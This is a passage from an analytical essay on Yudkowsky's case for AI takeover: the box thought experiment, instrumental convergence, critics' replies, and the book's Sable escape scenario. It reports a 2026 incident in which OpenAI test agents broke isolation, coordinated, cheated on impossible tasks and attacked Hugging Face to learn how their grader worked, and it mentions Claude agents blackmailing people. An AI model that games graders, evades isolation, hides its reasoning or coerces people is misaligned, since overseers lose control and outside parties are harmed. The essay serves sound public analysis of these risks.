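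Yudkowsky replied that such objections consider only the technology people know about. He asked Fridman to imagine sending the plans for an air conditioner back 1,000 years. People then could study every part of it, and even build it, and still be surprised when cold air came out, because they did not know how pressure and temperature are related. People facing a superintelligence would be in the same position, so they cannot conclude that it has no quick method just because they see none.

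The example shows that a design can surprise even people who have it in front of them. But it also helps Kaveh's case, because nobody could have built an air conditioner 1,000 years ago without electric motors, airtight metal tubing or a suitable refrigerant. Most of the centuries since went into making such things and into the experiments that revealed the laws of gases. So a captive with perfect plans would still have to wait for an industry that could carry them out.

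His wait would be shorter if people built that industry for him. *The Industrial Explosion* agrees that a shortage of physical facilities for experiments may hold some technologies back at first, but expects huge incentives to automate physical work, because cheap labor could relieve hunger and disease and rival states will compete for new weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and guesses that AI will need about ten, partly because it can organize its own adoption. On these estimates, the physical bottlenecks would last for years or a decade, and an AI could wait while people voluntarily removed them.

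Yudkowsky does not expect to have those years, because he thinks a superintelligence could master biology and use living things in place of factories. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that organisms are so complex that no mind will ever fully understand or control them. That may well be true, but farmers bred useful plants and animals for thousands of years without fully understanding them, and an AI would not need complete control either. It would need reliable results without many visible failures, which is much harder than breeding wheat. If failures alert people, the AI too would have to succeed on its first critical try.

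Kaveh's case is strong against a takeover that starts from today's factories and armies and happens within a few years, but weaker against one that starts after people have handed much of both to machines. The air conditioner example is a reason to doubt any such estimate, but it isn't evidence that a fast route exists.

### Why would it want to?

The captive leaves the box before the story gives him anything to do outside. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals call for the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. A mind that wants to close farms and one that wants to calculate digits of pi both do better if nobody switches them off and if they have more computers. One listener asked why a mind made of code, with no natural lifespan, should be impatient with slow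 aliens. By the logic of instrumental convergence, it has reason to hurry because the aliens might delete it or build a rival while it waits.

The claim is about what would be useful to an AI, which depends on its aims. An AI that only wants to finish a report within the hour gains little from conquering anything, and an AI that cares whether people consent has a reason not to. The danger comes from aims that are large, lasting and indifferent to people. Yudkowsky thinks training is likely to produce such aims by accident. His main evidence is again human evolution, and Soares summed up its lesson on the podcast Clearer Thinking as "You don't get what you train for." On Bankless, Yudkowsky's example was ice cream instead of contraception. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, salt and fat because these came in honey and cooked gazelle, and then people invented ice cream, which satisfies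 that taste better than anything in nature.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, attacked this comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope published it in March 2023 about the Bankless interview, but it applies equally to what Yudkowsky told Fridman. Evolution shapes the genome, which sets up how a person learns, much as training code sets up how a network learns. Gradient descent directly adjusts the numbers that store what a network has learned, whereas evolution does not write a person's values into the brain. People today come to love ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, not by being trained on gazelle and then encountering ice cream. In Pope's terms, this is a fresh learner trained on new data, so it is little evidence of how an already trained AI will behave in a new situation. The practical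 lesson Pope draws is that an AI shouldn't be rewarded for bad actions.

Pope is right that this makes human history poor evidence about trained networks, but Yudkowsky's conclusion can still be correct, and there is now some direct evidence. Training in conversation did not prevent blackmail by the Claude models when they acted as agents. Each model was a single system in a new situation, which is exactly the case that Pope wanted to separate from evolution. Better training then removed much of the fault, as Pope would have predicted. It is also hard to avoid rewarding bad actions when the raters cannot recognize them, and Pope concedes that developers often do not know exactly what their reward systems reward. An AI that kept learning after its release would be closer to the person with the ice cream, because the world would supply rewards that its makers had not chosen.

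Yudkowsky also expects strange aims because, as he told Patel, a network can predict people without resembling them. At about 2:50 in the interview, Fridman suggested that there was something deeply human in the training text. Yudkowsky called it only a shadow of humanness. He had said on Bankless, as what he called a wild guess, that a system trained to predict humans might come to like small imitations of them that are easier to predict.

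Pope thinks that models trained to predict do not want to predict. People's brains constantly predict what they are about to see, yet nobody longs to sit in a dark room where the predictions would always come true. Pope later admitted that this overstated the human case a little. The argument counts against the guess that such models want to predict, but it also separates what a system is trained to do from what it wants, which is half of Yudkowsky's position. They disagree about what such a system would want instead. Pope expects something fairly human, because the brain and the best AI systems both learn mostly by prediction with some reward added, and because nearly all the training data comes from people. As evidence that such networks vary less than expected, Pope cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, in a network with almost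 30 million. The experiment shows that networks trained alike can turn out alike, but it leaves open whether they turn out like people.

Another listener made a similar objection to the box story. Yudkowsky had put a human among aliens, the listener said, and so had assumed that the mind and its makers would be foreign to each other. The listener argued that an AI that has learned from human writing would be more like a human in a box among humans. An army of von Neumanns, in the listener's view, would not try to kill everyone, even if it badly wanted to end factory farming. The listener compared this to finding the highest point of a curve, where different methods reach the same answer. Someone replied that such methods usually stop at the nearest peak, so where they end up depends on where they start.

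Training on human data probably does make an AI's aims less foreign, which should lower the estimate of how often it would want people dead. But von Neumann is an awkward example to reassure people with, since around 1950 he favored a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The mind in the box was also human. Fridman was to act from ordinary compassion, and the aliens still lost control of part of their world. An AI with the same compassion and the same readiness to act on it without consent would have the same reason to intervene on Earth, which also has factory farms.

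## How was his picture of takeover received, and how has it fared since?

Fridman's YouTube channel had more than two million subscribers in March 2023, and many of them had probably never heard of Yudkowsky. On LessWrong, where people had argued about his ideas for years, one commenter expected the episode to attract more newcomers than either the Bankless interview or the TIME article. Others were glad of the reach but found the box exchange painful to listen to, and complained that Fridman changed the subject whenever Yudkowsky was getting to his point. Someone suggested that Yudkowsky should have offered Fridman a few escape plans to choose from.

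Another listener made the more serious complaint that Yudkowsky had never properly explained why an AI with harmless-looking goals would seek resources and resist being switched off. Newcomers, the listener thought, would therefore assume that something else had to go wrong before the AI came into conflict with people. The complaint is fair, because the captive in the box story has a cause that most people recognize as moral, and this hides how little the argument depends on the cause. The written introduction by Bensinger and colleagues, published two years later, was clearer. It argues separately that a superintelligence would pursue goals, that they would probably be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal.

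There is little direct evidence of what the episode changed. Two people in the LessWrong thread said they were new to the site, and one of them was a regular Fridman listener. But an open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out eight days before the episode, and the TIME article one day before it, so nobody can say how much of that spring's alarm came from the podcast. The alarm also faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says more than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the public then moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

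The influence of Yudkowsky's wider work is easier to trace, and some of it is the opposite of what he wanted. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

### Later guests on the podcast

Several of Fridman's later guests took up the same questions. The physicist Max Tegmark, who came on two weeks after Yudkowsky, proposed an answer to the problem of the verifier. An AI could write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker that people fully understand could test the proof. Persuasive writing has no effect on such a checker. But somebody still has to define "safe" mathematically, which is easy for a sorting program and very hard for a system that acts in the world.

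The investor Marc Andreessen, a guest in June 2023, had argued in an essay that month that fear of a murderous AI is a category error, because evolution never gave machines a drive to survive. But instrumental convergence requires only a goal that the machine can't reach once it is off. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, told Fridman that December that the market would favor reliable AIs because customers would abandon the others. That probably works for faults that customers notice, but an AI that behaves well only until it no longer has to could fool customers, as it could other verifiers.

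Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In a June 2024 episode of the same podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky thinks people could align a superintelligence if they had enough time and could retry. Yampolskiy thinks they would have to get extremely complex software right the first time and then keep it free of fatal errors for a century or more. If the risk of a fatal error were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 100 years would be about 37% (0.99^100). To have a 90% chance, people would need to keep the risk to about 0.1% a year. But this assumes that the risk never falls, and a first aligned superintelligence might help make its successors safer.

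Fridman objected that there are only so many ways to kill a lot of people, and that people can prepare for them. Yampolskiy answered that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods available to humans. His argument is essentially the same as Yudkowsky's air conditioner argument and has the same weakness.

### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times reporter describes the book as a mass-market version of the case its two authors had made to insiders for years. The book therefore grew out of that older work, and there is no sign that the Fridman interview shaped it.

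The middle part of the book sets out "one possible extinction scenario", in the words of the publisher's description at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. A company runs an AI called Sable overnight on a vast number of chips to work on mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form that its makers cannot read, and it gets a copy of itself out without their noticing. It then spends a long time earning money and getting people to act for it, and it spreads a disease that makes people more dependent on AI. It becomes a superintelligence only near the end.

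The story keeps the speed, the copies and the unnoticed escape from the box thought experiment. It also makes three changes, each of which answers a difficulty that came up with Fridman or his listeners:

- Sable has strange aims left over from its training, so the reader is not distracted, as Fridman was, by whether the captive's cause is just.
- The authors commit themselves to a definite plan, which Yudkowsky had been wary of doing. They present it only as an illustration, but critics such as Kaveh at least have something to examine.
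- Sable starts out too weak to do without human industry, and has to wait for people to build what it needs.

The third change makes the story more believable. It also gives people much longer to notice that something is wrong, so the story depends more on them missing it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase and largely shares the authors' worries, wrote in *Book Review* that the book was much clearer than their earlier work and would probably persuade people. Even the founders of the AI company Mechanize, who were hostile to the book, called it the closest thing to a canonical argument for doom, in an essay that a LessWrong user reprinted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*.

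The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) criticised Yudkowsky's record, citing his past claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the reviewer added that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". That seems fair, since the failed prediction is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but his arguments should be judged separately.

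The Spectator's *The end is nigh* was much harsher and called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor analysis. Its best objection was to the book's proposal that nuclear powers monitor AI research everywhere and attack any country that persists with it. The reviewer thought this might well start a nuclear war that would destroy humanity before AI could. Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge after the TIME article by saying that force would be the last resort behind a treaty, and that countries would be less likely to need it if they announced this plainly. Deterrence sometimes works that way, but everyone has to know what counts as a violation, and that is harder to settle for computer programs than for missiles.

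The most probing criticism came from Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk. She argued that people get only one try if AI improves very suddenly, and that the book assumes such a jump without defending it. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump, because even gradual progress must reach a first point at which AI could take over. He is right, but how useful practice before that point is depends heavily on how fast AI gets there, so Collier's objection still matters.

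Yudkowsky had expected the title to put some readers off. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, and he thought somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded. In April 2022 he had announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", but by 2025 he was campaigning for a treaty. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with the 2022 post.

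### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

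Many of these agents had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible. They soon found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed an automated grader would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the cheating would have succeeded without the attack.

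OpenAI did not find out for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The box thought experiment depends on five conditions, and the incident bears on them unequally:

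| Condition in the box story | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The captive is fast | The agents organized and carried out the attack before OpenAI noticed |
| It is able enough to use the time | Together they did things that none could do alone, but nothing beyond skilled people |
| It can copy itself | OpenAI had started all the agents itself, and the attack did not depend on self-copying |
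| The box has some connection to the outside | It did, and the isolation failed |
| It wants something its captors do not | The agents wanted a passing grade by any means, with no sign that they wanted lasting power |

This is strong evidence that AIs can coordinate without permission and leave a test environment, and that their makers can miss both. Carlsmith had suggested keeping AIs from coordinating, and OpenAI had tried to do that here. The incident also supports Yudkowsky's point about verifiers, because the agents put most of their effort into looking successful to whatever was judging them. And it weakens the assumption that AIs with narrow aims are safe, because hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to pass a test, which is about as modest a goal as an AI can have.

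The incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence or takeover. The agents were not smarter than the people who studied them, and their activity died down after many of their runs ended. METR's account is also limited, because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered one week in July, and left much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a way to measure that, so it is best read as an expert's alarm. Her list of surprises is more informative. She had expected a few separate escapes and a theft of answer keys, but found large teams of agents that sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the others.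 The agents also pressured one another into such sacrifices, "in a very human way". This gives some support to those who expect AIs trained on human writing to resemble people, though in this case the resemblance made the agents more dangerous.

Mowshowitz thought the events were "exactly what has been predicted", and wrote in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that LessWrong readers would have dismissed them as too obvious in a story. The broad pattern had been predicted, but the details surprised even Cotra, who has written about AI takeover for years.

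The incident changed at least one prominent skeptic's mind. The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist, with views close to Andreessen's, and had argued that governments should wait for real evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading METR's findings, he decided in *It's worse* (2026) that such evidence now existed. The writer Glyn Moody also took the incidents seriously, but in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) he called the word "rogue" an unhelpful way of treating software as a person that obscures more important issues. One of these is surely that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a great deal of computing time, and that its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test.

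### "One Year Closer"

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year since the book's publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They note that the book was an instant bestseller and that Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in Congress that January. Most of the review is about AI agents. By their account, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and by the end of the summer several secret AI "civilizations", a term they borrow from Dwarkesh Patel, had risen and been wiped out. They describe swarms that acquired resources and internet access, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality.

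This is the vocabulary of instrumental convergence, and it makes the agents sound closer to the captive in the box than METR's account does. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since the post covers several months and METR studied one week. But METR traced the attack to a wish to fool a grader, and wanting internet access to pass a test still falls short of wanting to stay in operation for good. The post is more persuasive about the people involved. It points out that OpenAI did not begin to admit what had happened until the end of July, and that things then turned out to be much worse than the company had first implied. OpenAI was slow to see what the agents were doing, as Yudkowsky has always assumed the makers of a dangerous AI would be.

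### Christiano comes closer on speed

Paul Christiano is probably the best person to compare with Yudkowsky, because they have disagreed in writing for years. In 2018 Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so people would have plenty of warning. In 2021 the two compared forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AIs reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In April 2023, a month after the Fridman interview, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

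Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview Patel published in November 2026, he spoke as a private citizen and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. He said the risk of takeover in that year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. If superintelligence does arrive that soon, AIs will be able to overpower people before the economy has doubled once, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to the gradual transformation Christiano described in 2018. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, nevertheless thought that Christiano could have outlined much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

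Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree widely about the odds of takeover. If takeover could happen within the year only if someone built a superintelligence in that time, a 10% risk of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence would imply that about 30% of superintelligences take over. The figure would be higher if developers pressed ahead as fast as they could, because Christiano thinks the risk would then be well above 10%. Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster in that case. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times reporter that the chance of AI killing him was 99.5%.

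Christiano also has more hope than Yudkowsky that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence while they are improving, a method Yudkowsky rejected in the interview. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of success. Yudkowsky wants a halt that lasts for decades, while Christiano wants companies to pause further progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because a company whose work has been stolen cannot usefully slow down.

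### How fast, and does it matter?

Ege Erdil, one of the three authors of the Mechanize essay, now works at Google DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel expected a debate when he brought them together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) and was surprised by how much they agreed.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AIs can rapidly improve AI with a fixed stock of chips. If they can, better AIs would find better algorithms, which would make still better AIs, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. They also disagree about how much we can learn from the mostly pleasant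 behavior of today's AIs about the way far stronger ones would treat people. Kokotajlo does not expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, but he expects people to lose control unless companies slow down substantially.

Even Erdil's lower figure is high for an event of this size, and both men think the world needs a plan. Others in the field are closer to Kokotajlo. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. He also thinks lobbying the federal government would be among the most promising approaches only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack, so he expects that attack to have little effect on federal policymakers.

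These are mostly people who chose to work on AI or its dangers, so they are well informed but may be more worried than equally informed people who chose other work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, gave "maybe 20%" as the chance that misaligned AI will disrupt ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes both and complains that Hubinger announces the possible end of humanity like a fun piece of trivia.

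### "A science fictional storyline"

At a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, Wennerberg asked why campaigners against AI extinction risk and campaigners against data centers have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products seem more powerful and their ordinary harms less important.

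The claim that such warnings are meant to advertise AI companies fits Yudkowsky badly, since he wants governments to shut down the companies' largest projects. It is also a poor fit for Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of building something that could kill everyone. But a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. Altman's remark about the founding of OpenAI suggests that Yudkowsky's warnings did, and Mowshowitz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares admit their earlier efforts often went badly by their own standards.

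Marx also charged that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which could be true even if the danger of extinction is real. But extinction does not seem to get much attention outside a small circle. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) described Coxon's resignation as "the greatest-ever convergence of Armageddon and LinkedIn", then ranked the ways the world might end in the style of a sports tournament.
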